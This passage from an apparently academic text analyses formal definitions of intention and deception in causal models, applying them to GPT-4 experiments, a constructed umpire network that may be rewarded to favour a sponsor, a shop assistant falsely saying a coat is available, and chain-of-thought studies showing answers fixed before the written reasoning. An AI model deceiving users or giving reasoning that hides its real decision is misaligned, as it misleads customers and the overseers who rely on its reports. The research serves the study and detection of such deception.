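Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 that we instead ask whether the agent intends to involve the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose and that the agent foresees will harm them. The explorers and the pilot meet this condition, but Bob does not. Quinn's test avoids measuring closeness only because it no longer requires the agent to have intended the harm itself.

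### The war game with a belief variable

Deceivers can make the same kind of excuse as the explorers. For instance, the weak signaller might say that it wanted to prevent an attack and that the target's belief was a side effect.

The 2023 definition of deception does not resolve this, because it requires only that the signaller intend to cause the target's decision, not the target's belief. In the original war game, an intention to cause the belief cannot be stated, because the formal definition of intention applies to the values of variables and no variable represents the belief.

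Suppose we add a variable B, the target's judgement of the signaller, between the signal and the decision to attack. B is 1 if the judgement is "strong" and 0 if it is "weak". The target judges signallers who defend to be strong and those who retreat to be weak, and attacks if and only if B = 0. The target therefore responds to each signal as before, and always defending still earns the signaller 2.9 on average. Suppose also that a neutral observer sees the signal and reaches the same judgement as the target, but has no influence on the attack.

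| What we guarantee when the signaller is weak | What the honest policy earns | Does the signaller intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | |
| The target judges the signaller to be strong | 3.0 | Yes |
| The target does not attack | 3.0 | Yes |
| The observer judges the signaller to be strong | 2.8 | No |

The target's false belief is now an intended means of preventing the attack. The observer forms the same false belief for the same reason, but that belief is only a side effect. If deception requires an intention to cause the false belief, the signaller deceives the target but only misleads the observer. If indirect intent is enough, and the signaller knows that the observer is watching, it deceives both.

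The signaller could also admit that it wanted the target to think it was strong, but deny that it wanted the target to be wrong. This is partly true, since a true belief would have prevented the attack just as well. But the formal definition assigns intentions to particular settings. The signaller intends the belief in the setting where it is weak, and in that setting the belief is false, so the definition does not require a separate intention that the target be mistaken.

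The belief variable B must represent something other than the target's readiness to hold back, because that readiness is logically related to the target's decision and using it would break the rule about distinct events. B could instead represent, for example, a written assessment that the target's staff prepare before the commander decides.

Whether a signaller intends the staff's false belief also depends on whether the assessment affects the decision. Suppose the commander has standing orders to attack any army known to be weak, and to attack an army of unknown strength only if it retreats. The staff still write their assessment, but nobody uses it. Guaranteeing a favourable assessment then leaves the honest policy's value at 2.8. A weak signaller who knows about these orders still intends to prevent the attack, but does not intend the staff's false belief.

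The 2023 definition also counts this as deception, because the commander responds to each signal as before and would still attack if told that the signaller was weak. A definition that required an intention to cause the assessment would not count it as deception. Records of signals and attacks alone are not enough to determine which of the two models is right, but one could test this by changing the assessment without changing the signal.

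### GPT-4 and the translation

The same questions about means and side effects apply to language models. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys, then towards bananas once the user had said "monkey". By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means to making them say "banana". This verdict is fairly easy to interpret because the instructions specified both the goal and the intermediate step.

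The goal was less clear in another of their tests, published in 2024. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained dangerous instructions, and it did. The researchers then repeated the request with an extra sentence, in which the user named the dangerous subject and claimed to know the instructions already, and GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was supposedly guaranteed, so a simple application of the behavioural test implies that it had intended to give the user that knowledge.

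Ward and colleagues offer two readings of this result. In the first, the test gives the wrong verdict because the researchers and GPT-4 had different causal models. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with its dangerous subject until the extra sentence named it, just as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. If so, GPT-4 translated the text intentionally but explained something dangerous unintentionally.

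On the second reading, GPT-4 understood the text from the start. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless, and naming the subject may have changed how it weighed these two aims. The researchers say that GPT-4 may then have intended the user to gain the knowledge. Even so, it could have aimed only to translate accurately, with the user's knowledge as a side effect very closely tied to the translation.

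The extra sentence both claimed the knowledge and named the subject. Two more prompts could separate these effects. The table shows the response we would expect under each explanation.

| Extra sentence | GPT-4 wanted the user to have the knowledge | GPT-4 had not recognised the subject | Naming the subject changed GPT-4's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user claims to know the contents but does not name the subject | Does not translate | Translates | Translates |
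| The user names the subject but does not claim to know the contents | Translates | Refuses | Refuses |

These prompts could count against the simple verdict, but they would not help us choose between the two readings. A researcher could test the readings by asking GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the text was about. A wrong answer would support the first reading, but a right answer would support the second less strongly, since a system that can identify a subject when asked may not do so while translating. To settle the matter, we would need a variable for what GPT-4 recognised during the translation, which the behavioural test does not include.

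## Where a neural network's observation and decision are placed

Whether GPT-4 recognised the French text before translating it depends on what it observed and when. Ward and colleagues (2023) give a simpler example. A tennis umpire, whose view of the ball is 99% accurate, has to call it in or out. In one case the ball is out, but the umpire believes it is in and says so, and the player believes the call. The umpire intentionally causes a false belief but does not deceive the player, because he believes it too.

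The model of the umpire case has one variable for where the ball landed and another for what the umpire observed. The error happens between the two, before the umpire decides anything. In a neural network, each layer computes its values from those of earlier layers. The network often has no obvious point where observing ends and deciding begins, so the modeller has to choose one.

### A network that calls the ball

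In this constructed example, a neural network calls a ball in or out. Let X be 1 if the ball is in and 0 if it is out, each with probability 0.5. Let C be 1 if an irrelevant cue, such as a shadow on the line, is present and 0 otherwise. The cue is present with probability 0.1 wherever the ball lands. The network's first layer computes h1 = X, and its second layer computes h2 = max(h1, C). The network calls the ball in if h2 = 1 and out if h2 = 0.

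| Ball | Cue | Probability | h1 | h2 | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | Absent | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | In |
| In | Present | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | In |
| Out | Absent | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | Out |
| Out | Present | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | In (false) |

The player earns 1 for treating the ball as it really was and 0 otherwise. Ten of every eleven "in" calls and all "out" calls are correct, so the player's best policy is to follow the call.

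Here are two models of the network as an agent:

- In Model A, it observes h1 and C, and earns 1 when the player's decision equals max(X, C).
- In Model B, it observes only h2, and earns 1 when the player's decision equals X.

Both models contain the same equations for the layers, so they give the same result for any intervention on the ball, the cue or the layers. The network's policy is also the best available to it in each model. It earns 1 on average in Model A and 0.95 in Model B.

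We can check the three conditions for deception in the case where the ball is out and the cue is present. The proposition is that the ball is in.

In both models, the player believes that the ball is in, because the player treats it as in and would have treated it as out if told that it was out. This belief is false.

The network's belief differs between the two models. In Model A, h1 already shows that the ball is out, but the network still calls it "in" because the cue makes that the call with the higher reward. Knowing that the ball was out would not change its call, so it does not believe that the ball is in. In Model B, the network would get more reward by calling the ball "out" if it knew that the ball was out. It acts as if it knew the ball was in and would act differently if it knew otherwise, so it believes that the ball is in.

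The remaining condition is intention. In Model A, we can compare the network's policy with the honest policy of calling h1, which earns 0.95. If the player were certain to treat the ball as in when it is out and the cue is present, the honest policy would earn 1, the same as the network's policy. The network therefore intends the player's mistaken decision. All three conditions hold, so the network deceives the player.

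In Model B, calling h2 is as honest as the network can be, so we compare it with another policy, such as always calling "out". That policy earns 0.5, or 0.95 if the player's decisions are guaranteed to stay as they are. By the 2023 definition, the network therefore intends to influence the player. The 2024 definition instead assigns intentions to particular settings. Guaranteeing the player's decision only when the ball is in and the cue is absent is enough to raise the 0.5 to 0.95, so the network has no intention about the player's decision in the other settings, including the one where it is mistaken.

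This result is odd because the network cannot distinguish those settings. If we required a guarantee to cover every setting that looks the same to the agent, the network would intend the player's decision whenever its call is "in", which fits how Ward and colleagues describe their umpire. The verdict on deception is the same with or without this requirement, because the network in Model B believes its own call.

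### Which payoffs explain the behaviour

Model A and Model B differ in both the observation and the payoff, and the modeller cannot choose these independently. Let g(X, C) be the network's payoff if the player treats the ball as in, minus its payoff if the player treats it as out. If the network observes h1 and C, it can respond separately to each of the four combinations of X and C. Its behaviour is then optimal only if g(0, 0) ≤ 0 and the other three values of g are at least 0. In particular, the network must lose nothing when the cue makes the player wrongly treat the ball as in.

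If the network observes only h2, it has to treat all the cases with h2 = 1 alike. We still need g(0, 0) ≤ 0, but the other three values only have to be favourable on average:

0.45 g(1, 0) + 0.05 g(1, 1) + 0.05 g(0, 1) ≥ 0

So g(0, 1) can now be negative. If the network gains 1 when the player correctly treats a ball as in, it can lose up to 10 when the player wrongly treats one as in, and calling h2 will still be optimal. Any payoff that explains the behaviour with the detailed observation also explains it with the coarse one, but some payoffs explain it only with the coarse one.

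| What the network observes | The player's decision should equal | Is the behaviour optimal? | Verdict on the false call |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and C | max(X, C) | Yes | Deception |
| h1 and C | X | No, since calling h1 would earn 1 instead of 0.95 | Depends on how we treat an agent that errs |
| h2 | X | Yes | Mistake |
| h2 | max(X, C) | Yes | Deception |

The last row is a third model of the same network, in which the network never had the information that the ball was out. It would say "in" even if it had known, so it does not believe what it says. It also intends the player's decision, because always calling "out" would earn as much as the actual policy only if the player were certain to treat the ball as in whenever h2 = 1. The definition requires only that a deceiver not believe the proposition, so an agent that is indifferent to the truth can deceive without knowing the truth.

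### Finding decisions by experiment

Kenton and colleagues propose using experiments to find out which variables are decisions. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

The method relies on a distinction, also used by Hammond and colleagues, between a decision on one occasion and the rule that produces it. Every ordinary variable has a mechanism variable, which records how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. For a decision, the mechanism is the decision rule.

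In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% of the time if it chooses left. If the experimenters lower that probability to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, it will choose left, so its decision rule responds to the mechanism that determines where the cheese is.

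The procedure has three steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, with the others held fixed, and record which other mechanisms respond.
2. For each response, cut the changed variable off from everything it affects. If the response continues, the agent cares about that variable for its own sake, which is a sign of a payoff.
3. Cut the responding variable off from everything it affects. If the response stops, the variable was responding for the sake of its effects, which is the sign of a decision.

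The mouse also adapts to how slippery the ice is, but it would stop adapting if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Its position is therefore only a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct game under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which implies that agents can learn of the changes. This is a strong requirement for a trained network, because its policy usually stays the same after training even if its outputs start to have different effects. As with the thermostat, the agent is then the system together with the process that created it. A language model may be an exception, because a user can describe the new situation in the prompt, as in the test where an ambulance was on its way.

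The procedure also depends on the variables the modeller supplies. Kenton and colleagues show this with the example of a thermometer. Its designer draws a blueprint, which determines how the thermometer is built and so whether it reads correctly.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
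| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They consider all three results reasonable. If the causal model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself counts as the decision, because someone decided to produce that kind of thermometer.

The choice matters more in their example of a learning program with two parts, an actor that selects actions and a critic that predicts the reward for each action. If a modeller treats the critic as the only agent, the program wrongly seems to have no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward. The experimental procedure finds two agents, the actor, which follows the critic's advice, and the critic, which tries to predict accurately. A model with fewer variables contains a single agent, which does have an incentive to influence the reward.

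*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) takes the list of agents as given. Its example is a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that brakes when the detector signals, and it models all three as agents that make decisions. The paper's method shows which groups of agents could have prevented an outcome, given what the others did. In this model, the detector could have prevented the safe outcome by not signalling. If the modeller leaves the detector off the list, its signal becomes part of what the driving assistant observes. The second layer of the constructed network can change roles in the same way.

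### Rules for placing the boundary

The result of applying Kenton and colleagues' procedure to the constructed network depends on which parts training adjusted. Suppose training rewarded accurate calls and adjusted the second layer. With a different reward, the layer would have computed something else, so h2 is a decision in a model that includes it. The observations are then h1 and C. But a network with those observations could have scored 1 for accuracy, and this one scores only 0.95. Because it does not respond optimally, the theorem does not guarantee that the model is correct. If instead the two layers were already fixed and training adjusted only the step from h2 to the call, h2 would be an observation, as in Model B.

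A simpler rule is to count everything in the input as observed. By this rule, the network observed that the ball was out. The objection is that human perception also discards information. The light reaching an umpire's eyes may be enough to show that the ball was out, even though a shadow makes him see it as in. We would not say that he observed that the ball was out and ignored it.

One reply is that the umpire cannot use what his visual system has discarded, and would bet his own money that the ball was in. This suggests counting information as observed only if the system can use it for something besides the output in question. The rule is plausible for people, who can act on what they see in many ways, but less informative about a network with a single output. In the constructed network, h1 affects nothing except the call, so the rule would make h2 the observation.

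This may be too lenient. Suppose that C = 1 when a sponsor's player hit the ball, and that the network's owners rewarded it for favouring that player. The equations stay the same. With h2 as the observation, a payoff for accuracy still explains every call, so someone who did not know about the reward could take the network for an honest umpire that makes mistakes. The same problem arises if we always place the observation just before the output. However, a payoff for accuracy can explain only occasional false calls, because if most "in" calls were false, saying "out" would be more accurate.

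In this example, we learn more from the reward than from the boundary. If the network's payoff is for matching max(X, C), the false call is deception with either observation. If its payoff is for accuracy, only h2 makes the behaviour optimal, and the false call is a mistake. A researcher who knows what the developers rewarded can therefore start there. But this is only evidence about the network's payoff, since training can produce a goal other than the intended one, as it did with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

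A more direct test would give the final step of the network a separate input showing where the ball landed, then continue training with the original reward. The false calls should disappear under Model B and remain under Model A. However, further training produces a somewhat different network from the one whose calls we wanted to explain.

### The choices for a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer.

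Suppose a shop's assistant, built on a neural network, reads a stock list that shows a coat as sold out. It writes some reasoning and then tells a customer the coat is available. The modeller could place the decision at any of several points.

| Decision | What the agent observes | Consequence for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The token "available" | All the text before it, including the reasoning | The random choice of a token may explain it |
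| The whole message, with its reasoning | The stock list and the customer's question | The reasoning is part of the decision, not something observed beforehand |
| The whole conversation | The stock list and each of the customer's replies | It may be one step in a longer plan, or the assistant may correct it later |
| The policy produced by training | Training examples and rewards | The intention belongs to a training process that never encountered this customer |

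A token is often too small to treat as a statement, since "available" means something different after "not". The policy is often too large, because treating it as a single decision doesn't separate what the assistant does with one customer from what it does with another. A message or a conversation is closer to what we usually mean by a decision, but then the modeller has to say which alternatives the assistant could have produced.

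The observation can also be placed at several points. If it is the input text, the assistant observed that the coat was sold out. If it is an activation, one of the numbers that the layers compute, the assistant may have lost that fact before deciding, because later layers may not represent the line about the coat even when early layers do.

What an early or late layer represents depends on what the model has already written. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained with and without written reasoning. It uses probes, small programs trained to predict something from a network's activations. Without written reasoning, probes could not find the final answer in the early layers and were most accurate near the output. With the reasoning already in the text, they could find the answer at every depth. An early activation may therefore represent the question when the model has written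 no reasoning, but the conclusion when it has.

### When the answer is settled

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes out its reasoning, that reasoning cannot be an observation on which the decision depends. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 were designed to find out when this happens.

One method is to stop a model after each sentence of its reasoning and make it answer immediately, as Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. On multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed in about half of the examples.

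These figures depend on what counts as a change. The models often switched to another answer for a sentence or two and then back, about three times per piece of reasoning on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Datta and colleagues filter out such brief changes because they are unlikely to affect the final answer. An interruption also shows the answer the model would give if it had to stop, which may not be what it has decided. A student may guess the right option at the start of an exam question and still need to work through the problem to know whether to keep it.

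The result is very different for mathematics. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar experiment with two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. On problems that a model eventually got right, it could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time, and its accuracy rose gradually as it worked. But when given completed reasoning, the models tended to copy the stated answer instead of working through the steps again. The same text can therefore help a model reach an answer while the model is writing it, and later serve as little more than a source to copy the answer from.

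The difficulty of the question may explain some of this difference. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: a probe on its activations, an interruption, and another language model that reads the text. The models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large open models. On MMLU, which mainly tests recall, the probe and the interruption predicted the answer well from the start, long before the model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates.

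For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the benchmarks is less clear. In a separate comparison of DeepSeek models of different sizes on MMLU, probes predicted the answer better at the start of the reasoning for larger models. A boundary that suits a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one answering the same question.

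Other researchers look for the choice before any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe for yes-or-no answers at the last token before the reasoning starts. The researchers randomise which option letter means "yes", so the probe has to detect the answer rather than the letter. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether two small models would call a software tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

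A request and a list of tools often determine whether calling a tool makes sense, so a probe may detect that a suitable tool exists. That is closer to an observation than a decision, so the probe's result does not show that the models had already decided. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also changed the models' activations, adding or subtracting the average difference between activations before tool calls and before other responses. At the strongest setting, with written reasoning, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the change. An unrelated change to the activations reversed none.

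In one case, a user asked a model to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. After the intervention, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret such reasoning as justifying a choice that the intervention had forced on the model. But the intervention may have made the tool seem suitable, so that the model reasoned sincerely from a mistaken observation. The two explanations place the boundary between observation and decision differently, and the change in behaviour fits both. The researchers also applied the intervention while the model was writing, not just beforehand, so the result does not show that the activation before the reasoning fixed the choice.

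A probe's output can also reflect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which models considered several candidates. They trained two probes on the activations just before a model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it later answered correctly. With Qwen3.5-4B, one probe correctly predicted the candidate the model was about to name in 97% of cases, against 23% by chance. The other correctly predicted the final answer in only 22% of cases, against 19% by chance.

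The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate. This fits the evidence of early answers on easy questions. But the two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so they don't show what caused the reversal.

"Settled" can also mean different things. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that probes on the first few tokens of reasoning can predict whether the model will answer correctly. That does not imply that the model has already chosen an answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) looks for when a model's preference among a fixed set of answers becomes stable, whether or not that answer is correct.

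These measures detect a stable answer, one that does not change as the model continues to reason. The definition of belief depends instead on whether the answer would change if the model learned a particular fact, so none of the measures quite tests for belief. Suppose the shop's assistant misreads the stock list and decides early in its reasoning to tell the customer that the coat is available. If we tell it at the start that the coat has sold out, it tells the customer so, and by the definition it had believed the coat was available. If we tell it only at the end of its reasoning, it may keep the answer it has already justified, and by the definition it did not believe the coat was available. In that case, if it also intended to influence the customer, its mistake counts as deception only because we supplied the fact later.

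## Which verdicts carry over between a detailed and a coarse model

A shop's AI assistant may compute billions of numbers before telling a customer that a coat is available. An investigator's model might have only a few variables, such as what the stock list shows, what the assistant tells the customer and what the customer does. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a coarse model like this gives the same results as a detailed one for certain interventions. Even then, the two models can lead to different verdicts about what caused what and what anyone intended.

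### Matching the two models

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) give an example in which 99 people vote on a proposition and the campaign for it can run two adverts. The detailed model has a variable for each advert, each person's vote and the total number of votes in favour. The coarse model keeps the adverts, but replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33 voters, and the overall total with a variable for who won.

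We can compare the models in three steps:

1. Define a map from detailed states to coarse ones. Here, we add up the votes in each group and work out who won.
2. Match the interventions. Running an advert is the same intervention in both models, and fixing all 33 votes in a group matches fixing that group's total. Fixing one person's vote has no match, because it neither settles the group's total nor leaves it completely open.
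3. Check that two routes lead to the same place. We can intervene on the detailed model and convert the result into a coarse state, or make the matching intervention on the coarse model directly.

The requirement is τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, i′). Here L(u, i) is the detailed model's state in setting u after intervention i, and τ converts that state into a coarse one. H(u′, i′) is the coarse model's state in the matching setting u′ after the matching intervention i′.

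Beckers and Halpern define several versions of this relation. In the basic version, the modeller chooses which interventions to consider. A strong abstraction must pass the test for every detailed intervention that has a coarse match, and every coarse intervention must match a detailed one. A constructive abstraction is a strong one in which each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables, though some detailed variables may be left over.

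In all these versions, the map between states determines which interventions match. An earlier definition let the modeller match them freely, which hid causal differences between models. Suppose X1 determines X2 in one model, while the two are unrelated in another. If we match "set X1 to 1" in the first model with "set both to 1" in the second, and do the same for 0, the models give the same results. Each would count as an abstraction of the other, although X1 affects X2 in only one of them.

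Merging values can also hide differences that affect the outcome. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) considers a coarse model that records only whether someone took aspirin, when the actual dose was between 300 and 600 mg. The coarse model is exact only if every dose in that range has the same outcome. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of a type that raises the rate of heart disease and a type that lowers it. The effect of raising the total is ambiguous because it depends on which type we raise.

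### Swapping activations in a tiny network

To test whether a coarse model is an abstraction of a neural network, researchers can run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network has two neurons, with activations h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2, and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8.

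| Inputs x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The coarse model has a variable V1 that copies the first input, a variable V2 that copies the second, and an output that is true if both are 1. Suppose we match V1 with h1 and V2 with h2. We run the network on the inputs 0, 1 but take h1 from a run on 1, 1. In the coarse model, the same swap changes V1 to 1, so the output is "true". In the network, h1 + h2 is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". The coarse model is therefore not an exact abstraction of the network under this matching.

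The match succeeds if we rotate the axes we use to describe the activations by 20 degrees. Let y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 and y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2. Then y1 equals the first input and y2 equals the second, so the two neurons together represent both inputs, although neither neuron represents one input by itself. If we match V1 with y1 and V2 with y2, every swap has the predicted effect.

In larger networks, researchers cannot work out the rotation by hand. Geiger and colleagues introduce distributed alignment search, which starts with some rotation and repeatedly adjusts it so that more swaps have the effects the coarse model predicts. The share of swaps that have the predicted effects is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

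Researchers trained a network to take four inputs and judge whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The method found a rotation of the network's activations that fit, with 100% accuracy, a coarse model that first compares each pair. It also reached 100% on a language task, using a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the researchers could break the activations matched to that variable down into representations of the two separate words, so the network was storing both words and had not yet computed the relation between them. A variable for "this statement is false" might similarly get a perfect score in a network that stores only the statement and the relevant fact.

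### Causes can change under exact abstraction

If a coarse model is an exact abstraction of a detailed one, it gives the same result as the detailed model for every intervention the comparison covers, so simple but-for dependence carries over. For example, if the bottle in the detailed model would have stayed intact if neither throw had happened, the same is true in the coarse model.

Actual causes need not carry over. In the five-variable model of Suzy and Billy, we can substitute the equations for the hits into the equation for the bottle:

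BS = max(SH, BH) = max(ST, min(BT, 1 − ST)) = max(ST, BT)

This is the three-variable model. The two models give the same results for every intervention on the throws and the bottle, but under the 2005 definition Billy's throw is a cause only in the smaller one.

The stricter definitions of abstraction exclude the three-variable model, which leaves out the hits. Fixing SH at 0 rules out no combination of values for the throws and the bottle, so it corresponds to doing nothing in the three-variable model. But if only Suzy throws, fixing SH at 0 saves the bottle. The three-variable model is therefore an abstraction only if we limit the comparison to interventions on the variables it keeps. Beckers and Halpern accept such limits in some cases. For example, they let a model of an object's energy count as an abstraction of a model of its mass, height and velocity, provided that nobody changes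 the mass alone.

But Billy's throw can become a cause even under constructive abstraction. Suppose we merge SH and BH into one variable, K, that represents which rocks hit the bottle. Its values are "neither", "Suzy's only", "Billy's only" and "both". This loses no information, and every intervention on K matches one that fixes both SH and BH.

To test Billy's throw, we again suppose that Suzy did not throw. The bottle then shatters if and only if Billy throws, so his throw passes the necessity condition. It failed the sufficiency condition in the five-variable model because, with BH reset to its actual value of 0, neither rock hit the bottle. In the model with the merged variable, resetting K to its actual value restores both Suzy's hit and Billy's miss. The bottle therefore shatters, so Billy's throw also passes the sufficiency condition and counts as a cause.

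Under Halpern's 2015 definition, a single event that is a cause in a coarse model remains a cause in any model that adds variables without changing the results of the old interventions. Holding the same variables at their actual values shows that the event is a cause in both models. New causes can still appear, as Suzy's throw does when we add variables for whether each rock hits.

### Adding variables can add intentions but not remove them

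The same reasoning applies to the 2024 definition of intention. Suppose we add variables to a model but keep the same settings, observations, policies and payoffs, including the same reference policies, and the results of interventions on the old variables do not change. If an agent intended an outcome in the old model, then:

1. Some set of guarantees on the old variables made a reference policy at least as good as the agent's own.
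2. The same guarantees lead to the same payoffs in the new model, so the reference policy is still at least as good.
3. No smaller part of those guarantees was enough in the old model. Every smaller part also involves only old variables, so none is enough in the new model either.

The agent therefore intends the outcome in the new model too. The argument does not work in reverse, because the new model may contain guarantees that we could not express in the old one.

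In a simplified version of the charity example, Alice donates money instead of keeping it. Donating helps people (worth 1 to her), improves her reputation (also worth 1) and costs her 0.5. A single variable represents her total payoff of 1.5.

| What we guarantee if Alice keeps the money | Payoff if reputation is a variable | Payoff if we leave reputation out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| People get help | 1 | 1 |
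| Her reputation improves | 1 | Cannot be expressed |
| Both | 2 | Cannot be expressed |

If the model includes reputation as a variable, keeping the money is as good for Alice as donating only when we guarantee both her better reputation and the help people get, so she intends both. If the model leaves reputation out, its value to her becomes part of the direct effect of donating on her payoff. Guaranteeing that people get help then isn't enough to make keeping the money as good as donating, and there is nothing suitable to add. Ward and colleagues allow guarantees on payoff variables, but guaranteeing Alice's whole payoff would be enough by itself, so a set that also included helping would not be minimal. By the definition, she therefore does not intend to help anyone.

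We can restore the verdict by splitting her payoff into two variables, one for the value of helping and one for reputation minus cost. The second is worth 0.5 if she donates. If both people getting help and this second payoff are guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 1.5. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so helping is intended again, even though the model still has no variable for reputation.

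Adding a variable can change a verdict of deception in the same way. In the war game, if the reference policy is to always retreat and the signaller has a single payoff variable, the signaller does not intend the non-attack. Suppose we add a variable for the army's morale, which is high if the signaller does what its type prefers, and let the signaller's extra payoff of 1 depend on morale. Retreating earns 2.1 if we guarantee that there is no attack, and 3.0 if we also guarantee high morale when the signaller is strong. Defending earns 2.9, and retreating can't match that with any smaller set of guarantees. The signaller therefore intends the non-attack, including when it is weak, so it deceives the target.

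These extra intentions can be wrong. Suppose Alice gets a payoff of 1.5 if she donates and 0 otherwise, and donors automatically receive a newsletter, which she does not care about. We then add a variable for a badge that only donors receive, and change the payoff equation so that she gets 1.5 if she donates or if she has both the newsletter and the badge. Nobody who keeps the money has the badge, so every intervention on the old variables has the same result as before. But guaranteeing both the newsletter and the badge makes keeping the money worth 1.5, while guaranteeing only one of them leaves it worth 0. By the definition, Alice now intends to get the newsletter. Only an intervention on the badge could show that the new payoff equation is wrong.

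The table shows how adding variables can affect each kind of verdict if the results of interventions on the old variables stay the same. The two rows on actual causes leave out normality.

| Verdict | Can extra variables remove it? | Can extra variables create it? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for dependence | No | No |
| Actual cause, 2005 definition | Yes, as with Billy's throw | Yes, as in Halpern's alternating models |
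| Single event as a cause, 2015 definition | No | Yes, as with Suzy's throw |
| Intention, 2024 definition | No | Yes, as with Alice's helping |
| Functional belief | No | No |

The last two rows also assume that the settings, observations, policies and payoffs stay the same. Functional belief depends only on how an agent acts and how it would act if it knew whether a proposition was true, so variables that leave these responses unchanged cannot affect it. Adding such variables therefore preserves a finding of deception, which combines an intention with facts about belief, but may overturn a finding that there was no deception.

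This is the opposite of Halpern's result for single events under the 2005 definition with normality, where only a finding that something was not a cause is sure to carry over.

### When the observation or the decision moves

The guarantee about intention requires both models to have the same observations, decisions and payoffs. Models A and B of the umpire network have the same equations but different observations and payoffs, and the honest policy of calling h1 is available only in Model A. The proof compares the same policies in both models, so it does not apply to this pair, and the verdicts on deception differ.

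Coarsening a decision can remove the comparison that a verdict of intent depends on. Xia and Bareinboim describe insurance companies that offer three plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under the expensive plan and one of the cheap plans, but only 10% of the time under the other cheap plan. Suppose a company sells the bad cheap plan because it gains whenever a claim fails. Compared with selling the good cheap plan, the company intends claims to fail, since it would have no reason to prefer the bad plan if claims were certain to fail under both. This comparison is impossible in a model with only the values "cheap" and "expensive", because the two cheap plans share a value.

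The coarse model can still be useful for predictions. Xia and Bareinboim's projected abstraction method treats an intervention on a coarse value as a random choice among the detailed values it covers. In their example, the companies sell the two cheap plans equally often overall, so choosing between them with equal probability gives a 50% success rate. This figure is correct for the market on average, but it leaves out the choice that reveals the company's intention.

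Splitting one setting into several can remove an intention. Model B has three settings in which the umpire network calls the ball in, and the network intends the player's decision only in the most common one. If a single setting represented all three, the network would intend the player's decision in all of them, including when the call is wrong.

### When the match is only approximate

Coarse models of trained networks are rarely exact. Approximate abstraction measures how much the result of intervening on the detailed model and then translating to the coarse one differs from the result of translating first and then intervening. The general measure in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) needs a way to score these differences, a probability for each intervention and a way to combine the scores, such as averaging. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest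 difference instead.

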